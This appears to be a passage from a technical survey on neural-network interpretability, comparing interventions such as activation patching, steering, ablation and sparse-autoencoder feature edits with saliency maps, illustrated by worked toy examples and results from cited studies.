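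*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The data for these models already come in suitable pairs, with one reply marked by people as better. A researcher can copy activations from the worse reply's run into the better one's and measure how much of the score gap disappears.

Steering changes an activation without replacing it. The researcher picks a direction v and a strength α, and sets

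h′ = h + αv.

Steering adds v to h and leaves the rest of h in place, whereas a patch brings in everything that the source run put there. Steering adds the same amount whether or not the feature was present, while the erasure that Lasri and colleagues performed on BERT subtracts as much of a direction as the vector contains. The researcher then compares outputs at several strengths, including zero. If adding v makes a behaviour appear, later layers can respond to that direction, but the network may not have used it to reach its answer without steering.

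### A network that adds three numbers

Patching is a stricter test when the hypothesis predicts the exact output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that receives three numbers, a, b and c, and returns their sum. Its correct answers don't show how it adds them. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b, stores the result at a location L, keeps c somewhere else and adds the two at the end.

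Suppose we run the network on the source input (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at L, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9. We then run it on the base input (1, 2, 3), for which the normal answer is 6, and replace the activation at L with the saved one. If the hypothesis is right, the later layers will add the 9 from the source to the 3 from the base and return 12, which neither input gives by itself. An answer of 6 would mean that L makes no difference here, and 15 would suggest that L already holds the complete sum.

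This single test cannot show that L holds a + b, because each source number is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base. If L held a + c, the patched run would give 4 + 2 + 6, which is also 12, and b + c would give the same result. An explanation of the method from the Stanford AI Lab avoids this problem by using (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The patched run would then give 14 if L held a + b, 13 if it held a + c and 12 if it held b + c. Geiger and colleagues require the network to match the hypothesis on every pair of inputs, which rules out coincidences of this kind.

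Even a perfect match doesn't show that L stores the sum of a and b, because L could be a vector that stores the two numbers separately. Copying the whole vector would move both numbers and produce the same output as moving their sum. To distinguish these cases, one has to patch parts of L separately and see whether a can change without b. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares such hypotheses for a GPT-2 small language model trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the model might hold all three numbers separately, hold one of the three possible pairs as a sum, or hold the total. The paper tests each possibility by patching part of the layer's activations.

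The match is seldom perfect for a real network, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the network gives the predicted output. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One was a version of BERT that got 88% of a difficult test set right, and the other was an older type of network that got 46%. They hypothesized that a network first works out the relations between matching phrases, then combines them to get the relation between the whole sentences. The patching results showed that BERT partly followed this structure, but gave no evidence that the weaker network did.

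An attribution score would be less informative about the adding network. On the input (1, 2, 3), the state for a + b and the state for c both represent 3. Each contributes 3 to the total, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give them equal scores. The patch distinguishes them because it replaces the 3 with 9 in the state for a + b and with 6 in the state for c.

### Necessity and sufficiency

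A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if inserting it makes the behaviour appear. A researcher can test both by patching activations between runs on two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Noising tests necessity by copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Denoising tests sufficiency by copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and checking whether the behaviour appears.

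The two tests can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose component C becomes active only if A and B are both active, and that all three are active on the clean prompt and none are active on the corrupted one.

- Noising A switches C off, and so does noising B. This test correctly shows that C needs both.
- Denoising A does nothing, because B still has its corrupted value. Someone who ran only this test would miss A and, by the same reasoning, B.

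If C needs only one of A and B, the results reverse. Noising A alone has no effect because B keeps C active, while denoising either one switches C on. So a component that fails a necessity test may still be one of two that the network uses for the same purpose.

Sufficiency is easy to overrate, because restoring a late component also restores whatever earlier components contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are all necessary. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the head's copying.

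### Twenty units for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues got both kinds of evidence from a scene classifier. They matched units to concepts and then silenced those units, a method they call network dissection.

Silencing the top 20 units for ski resorts reduced accuracy on that scene to near chance, so recognizing ski resorts depends on at least some of those units. Keeping only those 20 preserved most of that accuracy but reduced accuracy over all 365 scenes to 2.1%, so they are nearly sufficient for recognizing ski resorts but for little else.

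Units chosen because silencing them lowers accuracy on a set of images will look important on those same images. Bau and colleagues avoided this bias by ranking the units on training images and measuring the effects on separate ones. They repeated the experiment for every scene. Silencing a scene's top 20 units reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0% on average, while silencing all the other units reduced it by 3.6 percentage points.

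The 20 units also help the network recognize scenes other than ski resorts. Ski resorts are one scene in 365, so misclassifying every one of them would lower accuracy over all scenes by at most 0.27 percentage points. Silencing the 20 units lowered it by 0.7 points, so the rest of the loss must have come from other scenes. This fits another finding from the same study, that the units matching a concept most closely tend to be important for several scenes. A unit that detects snow or trees, for example, would help identify many scenes besides ski resorts.

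They then used the important units to examine adversarial attacks, which make a network give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. One attack made the network label a ski resort a "bedroom". It lowered the activations of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of the units for beds, heads and sofas where the picture contained none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those the silencing experiments had identified as important to the original class and the false one. This is an observation rather than an intervention on the units, but it supports the importance ranking with images that weren't used to produce it.

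### Trees and doors in an image generator

A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Its units act before the picture exists, so the effect of intervening on a unit is visible in the picture. If a unit helps draw trees, silencing it should remove trees.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, developed the method for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that resemble their training photographs. They forced a set of units U to zero to get one picture and to a high constant to get another. A separate vision model then marked the pixels that showed a given object, such as a tree. The average causal effect of the units is

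(average share of tree pixels with U forced on) − (average share with U forced off).

The effect is averaged over many pictures and locations and scaled by how common the object is. This measure is needed because a unit can be active wherever trees appear without causing them. Silencing units chosen for their causal effect removed more trees than silencing the units that best matched the trees' locations.

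In the later paper's generator of outdoor church scenes, silencing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so these units are not strictly necessary for drawing a tree. In a generator of kitchens, one unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Some pictures had large windows while that unit was inactive, so other units can probably draw them too.

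Bau and colleagues also set 20 door units to high values at chosen places in the church scenes. A door appeared when the place was on a building, and its size and style suited the wall. The intervention worked especially well on top of an existing window. It almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree, even though the activation values were identical. The door units are therefore sufficient only when activations elsewhere represent a suitable surface. Averaging the causal effect over all locations would hide this dependence, because it would combine the successes on walls and the failures in the sky into a single moderate number.

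### Which output to measure

An intervention changes many outputs at once, and reporting different ones can reverse the conclusion. In 2018 this led to a dispute about class-selective units, which respond much more strongly to one class than to the others.

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity with the index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They silenced units one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall error grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to this damage, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units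 tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks by examining such units might mislead researchers. They added that they had tested selectivity for classes, and that selectivity for features might be different.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) and measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in their scene classifier responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Silencing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50%. The more selective a unit was, the larger its effect on the class it affected most.

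Both sets of measurements can be right, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A unit can be crucial to one class and barely affect overall accuracy. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the drops for each class. If removing the bed unit had affected only hostels and bedrooms, it would have lowered overall accuracy by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points.

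Zhou and colleagues prefer to measure the largest accuracy loss among 365 classes, but the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be high even when silencing a unit has no systematic effect. The stronger evidence is that the affected classes make sense. Silencing the bed unit lowered accuracy on scenes with beds, and silencing the waterfall unit lowered it on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Silencing random groups of units also had a negligible effect on a class, whereas silencing its five most important units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%.

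The dispute later moved to whether a network needs to become selective in the first place. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a unit from a finished network cannot answer this, though it may show whether the network relies on selectivity. Researchers instead have to train networks with more or less selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning during the first rounds of training, which a test of the finished network would miss.

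Researchers face a similar choice of measure with language models. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", they could record the probability of "Mary", whether "Mary" ranks first, or the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John". Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most. It is unaffected by components that raise both logits equally, and it reflects contributions too small to change the top answer. Probability distorts the size of such contributions, because adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

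The logit difference can also mislead. On the corrupted prompt the model favours the wrong name, so a patch that damages the model and makes its predictions less confident in general will narrow the gap and appear to partly restore the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately and comparing several measures.

### Family trees in a language model

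Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, combined patching, averaging and a form of steering to study how models store relationships described in a prompt. They tested 11 openly available models on family trees, age comparisons and similar problems. A typical prompt is "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", from which the model has to infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The results below come from Gemma-3-27B, and most recurred in the other models that could do the task.

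The first experiment tested two hypotheses about how the model stores the fact that Alice is Beth's mother. The activations at the word "Beth" might contain a label such as "has mother Alice", or they might contain Beth's name and a marker for her place in the family tree. Qin and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona", and copied the activations at the first "Eve" over those at the first "Beth". If the activations held a label, this would have copied "has mother Daisy", and the model would have named Daisy as Eve's mother. The model's answers instead favoured Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, which put Eve in Beth's place in the first family.

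If an activation is roughly the sum of a name and a place, it should be possible to change the place alone. Qin and colleagues recorded the activations for the same name in two places and subtracted one from the other, which should cancel the name and leave the difference between the places. They added this difference to the activations for one person in a new family and subtracted it from those for another. The model then answered as though the two people had swapped places. Because the difference came from a prompt with other names, this is good evidence that the model represents places in much the same way whoever occupies them.

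Qin and colleagues next examined how the model looks this information up. In attention, each word has a key vector, which determines when later words retrieve its value vector. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model might first use Beth's name to find her place in the tree, then use her mother's place to find the mother's name. If so, it would need names only in the earlier keys and the later values. They erased names from all the other keys and values by replacing each with its average over prompts with different names, a targeted form of mean ablation. The model still answered correctly, but it failed when they kept names only in the earlier values and later keys.

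A search then narrowed the name information to a small set of keys and values spread across many layers. Qin and colleagues replaced the values that linked Alice's place to her name with those for Daisy. The model now gave Daisy as Beth's mother but still gave Beth as Alice's daughter. These answers cannot both be true in one family tree, which shows that the edit changed one direction of lookup and left the other intact.

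A final experiment tested whether the models work out distant relationships as they read or only when asked. Qin and colleagues took the activations for the second statement, "Beth has daughter Carol", from a prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother, and put them into a prompt in which Beth was Alice's daughter. If the models had already worked out how Carol was related to Alice, they should have answered that Carol was her sister. They mostly still answered that Carol was her granddaughter, so they seem to combine the stored links when the question arrives. But in some conditions, especially with family trees, the answers shifted towards those from the prompt that supplied the activations, and sometimes matched them closely. Qin and colleagues don't know why the models rely on the earlier computation for some questions but not others.

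## The argument for interventions, premise by premise

Let F be a learned feature, such as snow in the scene classifier. The case for treating an intervention on F as stronger evidence than a saliency map rests on four premises:

1. To say that a network uses F is to say that its output would change if F alone changed.
2. A saliency map of the input leaves open which feature of the highlighted pixels matters.
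3. Changing F gives different results depending on which of those features matters.
4. A result is stronger evidence for a claim the more its probability differs between that claim and its rivals.

If all four premises are true, an intervention tests the claim that the network uses F more strictly than a saliency map does. Each premise needs some qualification, and several less demanding methods can also distinguish between the rival explanations.

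### What counts as using a feature

Image classifiers commonly contain normalisation steps, which rescale activations to a standard range. Deleting one would disrupt nearly every output, but we wouldn't conclude that the network uses that step to recognise ski resorts in the way it uses snow. If any change in the output counted as use, almost every part of a network would count as used for almost every output.

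The effect therefore has to be specific. If the network uses snow to recognise ski resorts, removing snow should lower the "ski resort" logit much more than the logits for kitchens and offices. It should also lower the "ski resort" logit more than an equally large change elsewhere in the activations does. Bau and colleagues found a specific effect of this kind when they silenced the 20 ski-resort units.

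In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no concept. A researcher looking for such a distinction can't rely on a plausible label and has to argue from effects alone. To help establish that an effect comes from the feature itself, the paper recommends comparing the intervention with pushes in random directions, controlling for the overall size of the activations, checking that the model still writes fluently, and repeating the test in other contexts. It also recommends choosing the feature and the outcome on one set of data and measuring the effect on another, because a search through many features and outcomes will turn up some striking pairs by chance. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments of its own.

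Interventions that use sparse autoencoders need a further control. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a model's activations imperfectly, so passing them through it changes the output even if no feature is edited. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edited run with a run in which the activations pass through the autoencoder unedited.

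The definition of use also has to allow for networks in which other parts make up for the loss of F. The output may then hardly change even though the network was using F. A specific effect is therefore good evidence that the network uses F, but the lack of an effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### Many features in the same pixels

A saliency map can fit more than one explanation of what a network has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied a network trained to play Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man. Its saliency maps often marked the score display as strongly as the player's own character. The network may have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or it may have memorised which move to make at each score, since the game runs the same way every time. The maps would highlight the score display in either case.

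Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the network collected, usually because its character died early. So the display mattered, as the map indicated. But the highlight on the score looked much the same whether the display was helping the network or misleading it, and the change in saliency was only weakly correlated with the change in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27).

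Researchers often read more into saliency maps than the maps show. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing networks. Of these claims, 40 described not only which parts of the input the network responded to but also why it behaved as it did. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

Maps of image classifiers have the same limitation. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from a picture, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and then predicts the class from those concepts. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) computed a separate map for each concept and found that some of the maps highlighted the same parts of the picture. Someone who saw only one of those maps might think the model had found that concept in the right place.

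Saliency maps can't easily point to features that have no particular location, such as colour, which is a property of the whole picture or object. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw saliency maps mentioned legs and tails more often when explaining a classifier's answers, and colour and background less often. The study suggests that maps may lead people to underrate such properties even when they are important.

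A defender of maps can reply that researchers can compare maps from several images. If the highlight follows snow onto flat fields and disappears from slopes without snow, the slope is probably not what matters. Atrey and colleagues did something similar with the game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks. Maps had highlighted a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation was that the network had learned to aim at such gaps. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker in one direction and stronger in the other. The network may still aim at gaps in familiar places, but the maps don't support the idea that it aims at gaps in general.

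A varied set of maps is better evidence than a single map, but much of the improvement comes from changing the input, and some features are hard to separate that way. Snow, for example, is nearly always white, so pictures that contain one without the other are rare.

### Two networks with the same map

A tiny example shows what an intervention can add. A picture has two pixels, p₁ and p₂, both equal to 1. Two networks, A and B, compute the same two hidden units from it:

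u = (p₁ + p₂)/2 and v = p₁ · p₂

Unit u holds the average brightness, and unit v is active only if both pixels are lit. Network A outputs u, and network B outputs v. Both networks encode both features and output 1 for this picture, but A uses only u and B uses only v.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives both networks the same map. In A, the slope with respect to each pixel is always 0.5. In B, the slope with respect to one pixel equals the value of the other, which rises from 0 to 1 between the black baseline and the actual picture, so the slope averages 0.5. Each pixel therefore scores 0.5 in both networks. This is a small example of the limit that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for scores of this kind. Setting u to zero and leaving v alone distinguishes the networks, because A's output drops from 1 to 0 while B's stays at 1.

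Several other measurements separate them too:

| Measurement when p₁ = p₂ = 1 | Network A (outputs u) | Network B (outputs v) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients for the two pixels | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Plain gradient for the two pixels | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Output after setting p₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient at u | 1 | 0 |
| Output after setting u to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing one pixel requires no access to the inside of the network, and computing the gradient at u requires no change to its activations. So the example shows that one particular kind of map can't tell A from B, not that telling them apart requires intervening on a learned feature.

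Researchers have built methods on gradients at internal features. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), for example, extends gradient-based scores to individual hidden units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know how sensitive a network's "zebra" logit was to stripes. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped pictures from those for random ones, which gave them a direction c for "striped". The sensitivity for one picture is then

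∇h(a) · c,

where a is the vector of activations in the chosen layer and h computes the logit from it. This is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move towards "striped". The final score is the share of zebra pictures for which the rate is positive. Any set of pictures will produce some direction, including a meaningless set, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They kept a concept only if its score differed consistently from one half.

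### What an edit and a gradient each miss

Editing the input can't distinguish networks that compute the same function in different ways. Suppose two hidden units both hold p₁ · p₂, and network C reads one while network D reads the other. C and D give the same output for every picture, but setting one of the units to zero can change the output of only the network that reads it. Likewise, editing sentences could not have shown Lasri and colleagues that BERT stops using a noun's own copy of its grammatical number in its later layers.

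The gradient at a hidden unit would tell C from D, but it can miss the effect of a large change. Suppose the output is

y = min(1, u)

and u = 3. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if u rises or falls slightly, so the gradient at u is 0. Setting u to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This is saturation again, now at an internal feature such as snow.

The gradient of 0 is the correct answer to whether a slightly less snowy picture would have got the same label, and the drop of 1 is misleading for that question. But the large change is more relevant to whether the network used snow to reach its answer.

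Integrated gradients can recover the effect here if it is applied to u instead of the pixels. As u goes from 0 to 3, the slope is 1 for the first third and 0 after that. The average slope is ⅓, and multiplying it by 3 gives 1, the same as the ablation. But computing this average requires setting u to a series of intermediate values and running the rest of the network on each, so the method becomes a series of interventions.

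Intervening on a hidden unit avoids both problems because it acts on one representation and can remove the feature completely. Some methods fall between these categories. *SUNY* (2023) builds saliency maps by intervening on either image regions or filters inside the network. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) removes a visual cue from the region that holds it, separately at each depth of the network, to measure how much the cue controls the output at each layer.

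### The rivals that remain

An intervention can distinguish between explanations only if its result would differ depending on which one is true. Joshi and colleagues discuss a language model's refusals of harmful requests. Suppose a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse. Those activations may cause the refusal, or something else represented in an earlier layer may cause both. Changing the activations at that layer can distinguish between these explanations, which probing alone cannot do.

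A steering vector that reliably makes the model refuse may still combine several concepts, and a different vector might work just as well. According to Joshi and colleagues, the experiment shows that the researcher can control refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the vector is the only mechanism for refusal, or that it will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

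The intervention on F may also unintentionally change other relevant things. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from causal modelling. An example is moving a game character to a new position in order to study something else. Ablating a unit labelled "snow" is also fat-handed if the unit responds to clouds as well, because the ablation removes both.

These are good reasons to claim less than researchers often do, but they aren't reasons to prefer saliency maps. A highlight on the snowy part of a photograph is also compatible with a unit that mixes snow and clouds, and with several mechanisms at once. A researcher using interventions can run another to distinguish between the remaining explanations, such as restoring the activations for clouds but not for snow.

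### How far a result should change one's mind

The strength of evidence depends on how well a result separates two explanations. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. The odds someone should give the first explanation over the second after the test are their odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

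Suppose a researcher thinks the classifier is as likely to be recognising ski resorts by their snow as by their slopes. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Result | Probability if it uses snow | Probability if it uses slopes | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it uses snow, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A map highlights the snowy hillside | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
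| Silencing the snow units lowers the "ski resort" logit | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
| The same, if interventions often produce spurious effects | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |

The saliency map is weak evidence that the network uses snow. It nearly always highlights the hillside when the network uses snow, but it does so almost as often when the network uses slopes, because the snow lies on the slope. The intervention is slightly less likely to give the expected result when the network uses snow, but much less likely to give it when the network uses slopes. Most of this advantage disappears if silencing units often disturbs the network in ways unrelated to snow.

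Matching a single intervention with a ratio of 8 would take 18 independent maps with a ratio of 1.125 each. Maps of similar photographs are not independent, because snow and slope overlap in all of them.

Under the same assumptions, the map is more informative when it does not highlight the hillside. This happens with probability 0.1 if the network uses snow and 0.2 if it uses slopes, so it lowers the chance that the network uses snow from 50% to 33%. An intervention with no effect would lower it to 18%. Both figures assume that the methods usually detect a feature the network uses. A gradient map can miss such a feature because of saturation, and an ablation can miss one because other parts of the network compensate.

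Nobody knows the real probabilities, so one could choose numbers to favour either method, but experiments can constrain them. Clark and colleagues tested maps that highlighted a watermark almost equally whether or not the network relied on it, so the ratio for those maps and that question must be close to 1. For interventions, one can silence random groups of units and count how often the output changes as much as it did for the snow units. Zhou and colleagues found that silencing random groups had a negligible effect, which suggests that general damage seldom explains a large effect in networks like theirs. Their result doesn't rule out more specific mistakes, such as a snow unit that also responds to slopes.

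Pierucci and colleagues propose a formal version of this comparison. One statistical model, H₀, attributes the changes in output to differences between contexts and to the general effect of disturbing the activations. Another, H₁, adds an effect specific to the chosen feature. For data D from the intervention and its controls, the Bayes factor is

BF₁₀ = P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₀).

Each probability is an average over the effect sizes that the researcher considered plausible beforehand, so Pierucci and colleagues recommend choosing the models and setting those expectations before looking at the results. They also point out that the intervention, not Bayes' rule, justifies reading the answer causally. Applying the same formula to saliency maps would still not separate the effects of snow and slope.

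### Where a map or an edited input is better

The likelihood ratio depends on the question, and for some questions the map gives stronger evidence. Covering each region of a picture in turn can show whether the classifier relied on the hillside in the background or the building in front, but silencing a snow unit everywhere in the picture can't. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used maps from three gradient-based methods to check whether a model that predicts the shape of a bird's bill uses the part of the image showing the bill. The maps consistently highlighted other parts. This is a reason to distrust the concept's name, even though the maps don't show which feature the model uses instead.

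Saliency maps can fail even to show which part of an image matters. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, then measured accuracy with the captions removed. For cabs, this showed that the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. They then gave 50 people maps from two of these networks, computed with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. People correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

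This was a fairly easy test for a map, because the caption and the object occupied different pixels. It covered only two methods, and a trained engineer might have read the maps better. But removing the caption answered the question directly, so someone who can edit the input should probably do that in addition to looking at a map.

Editing the input also works well when the question is only about behaviour. To find out whether a company's model treats applicants differently by sex, one can change the sex stated on an application and compare the results, even without access to the model's activations. A careful edit can also keep the input realistic. Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game and let the game draw the screen, whereas blurring or masking part of a screen produces images that the game would never draw. Intervening on activations may put the network in a state that no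 realistic input would produce.

Finally, a researcher has to locate a feature before intervening on it, and testing many features takes a lot of compute. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that exact interventions need a forward pass for each component, and that a complete account of n components would need 2ⁿ passes because the components' effects don't add up. For 20 components, that is more than a million passes. A gradient-based map takes little compute and doesn't require knowing what the network has learned, so it can suggest where to look.

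Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps in this exploratory way and then testing what they suggest. While watching maps of Amidar, they thought enemies near the player were highlighted more strongly, as if the network had learned to respond to them. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak, at most −0.30, and had the wrong sign for two of the five enemies. When they moved the enemies, no correlation was stronger than −0.06.

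## Whether a learned feature does what its name says

Many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions with a single meaning, often with a sparse autoencoder. The label they give a direction is still a guess about what changing it will do, and interventions have confirmed some of these guesses and contradicted others.

### More features than units

The usual explanation for units with several meanings is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has units if it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap a little. Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features. It could use the directions

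d₁ = (√3/2, ½), d₂ = (−√3/2, ½), d₃ = (0, −1),

which point 120° apart. The second unit then rises equally for features 1 and 2, so its value alone cannot tell them apart. A later layer can still recover feature 1 by taking the dot product of the activations with d₁ and replacing negative results with zero. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the result is 1. If only feature 2 is present, the dot product is −½, which becomes 0. If both are present the result is ½, which is wrong, so the arrangement works well only for features that seldom occur together.

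Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated a 2022 experiment by Elhage and colleagues in which small networks learn to represent features in shared dimensions. Each network had to compress its input features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. With 40 features and 20 numbers, no features shared a dimension when all of them were always present, but 74% did when each was absent 30% of the time. Sometimes two features point in exactly opposite directions, so that a positive value means one and a negative value means the other.

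### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this compression. It has an encoder, which works out how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the layer's activations h from those values:

zⱼ = σ(wⱼ · h + bⱼ), ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j, and σ sets low values to zero. The vector wⱼ determines when the feature is active, and the direction dⱼ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both, along with the constants bⱼ and b, to minimise

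|h − ĥ|² + λ · (number of features with zⱼ above zero).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applied autoencoders with about 131,000 features to Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. On a typical word, 10 or 11 of those features are active.

The two goals conflict, and an accurate reconstruction doesn't mean the autoencoder has found the right features. Bal tested this on a small network that represented 22 known features. An autoencoder that could use 13 features at a time reconstructed the activations very well, but only 11% of the known features had a close match among its directions. An autoencoder limited to four features at a time had about 34 times the reconstruction error but matched all 22.

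Some error, h − ĥ, always remains, and an intervention has to allow for it. Jørgensen and Hansen set feature j to a chosen value α, rebuild the activations and add the error back, which gives

h′ = ĥ + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ + (h − ĥ) = h + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ.

So setting a feature's value amounts to steering along dⱼ by the difference between the new value and the old one. Setting α to 0 is ablation, which does nothing if the feature was already inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the error out and compares the reconstruction with and without the feature. Neither procedure can intervene on a concept that the dictionary lacks, because the model's information about it stays in the error.

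### Where the labels come from

Training produces features without labels. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active, and a person or a language model briefly describes what the texts have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists such descriptions for many models. Researchers often then steer the model with the feature at one typical strength to see whether the output fits the description.

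The descriptions depend on who reads the texts and which texts they read. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the apparent meaning of a neuron changed with the dataset used to look for it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) note that automatic descriptions tend to name particular words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), a second, blind labelling of one feature from the same texts produced two more labels.

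Even a perfect description of those texts covers only when the feature is active, which depends on wⱼ. The effect of changing the feature depends on dⱼ and on how later layers use it. A label based on activating texts therefore describes a correlation, as the output of a probe does. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing the label by raising the feature and checking the text that the model writes. If a feature represents references to Paris, raising it should produce more references to Paris.

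A feature may fail this test even when its label accurately describes what it detects. For example, a feature that is active on questions may help the model start an answer, in which case raising it would produce more answers, not more questions. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Arad and colleagues that distinguishes features that capture patterns in the input from features that have an understandable effect on the output. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's account of the same work, a feature seldom scores highly on both.

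### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which the output changed as expected from the features' labels. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model might simply associate Dallas with Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. They found features that seemed to represent Dallas, Texas and the request for a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

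A fall in the logit for "Austin" would have been much weaker evidence, because almost any damage to the model could cause it. General damage would not make the model name the capital of California, and neither would a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The hypothesis predicts one particular answer, as in the patching test on the network that adds three numbers.

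The result could also mean that the California features raise the logit for "Sacramento" whatever the question is. A test would be to swap the same features into a prompt about the state's largest city, which should produce "Los Angeles" if they represent the state. The swap also changed several features together, so it is stronger evidence for the group's label than for the label of each feature.

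### Features that detect a concept but steer weakly

Labels do less well when researchers test many features in the same way. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts among the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. An agent looking for a Portuguese feature, for example, could write test texts, see which features responded and submit one. The researchers scored each submitted feature on how well it separated texts with the concept from other texts, which for Portuguese included English texts about the language. They then steered the model with the feature and had another language model rate how relevant the output was to the concept, from 0 to 4.

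The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating texts, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. For steering, the best score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. The steering score is the gain in relevance, as a percentage of the four-point scale, over unsteered text or text steered in a random direction, whichever is higher. So the best agent's features raised relevance by about 1.3 points and the experts' by about 2.3.

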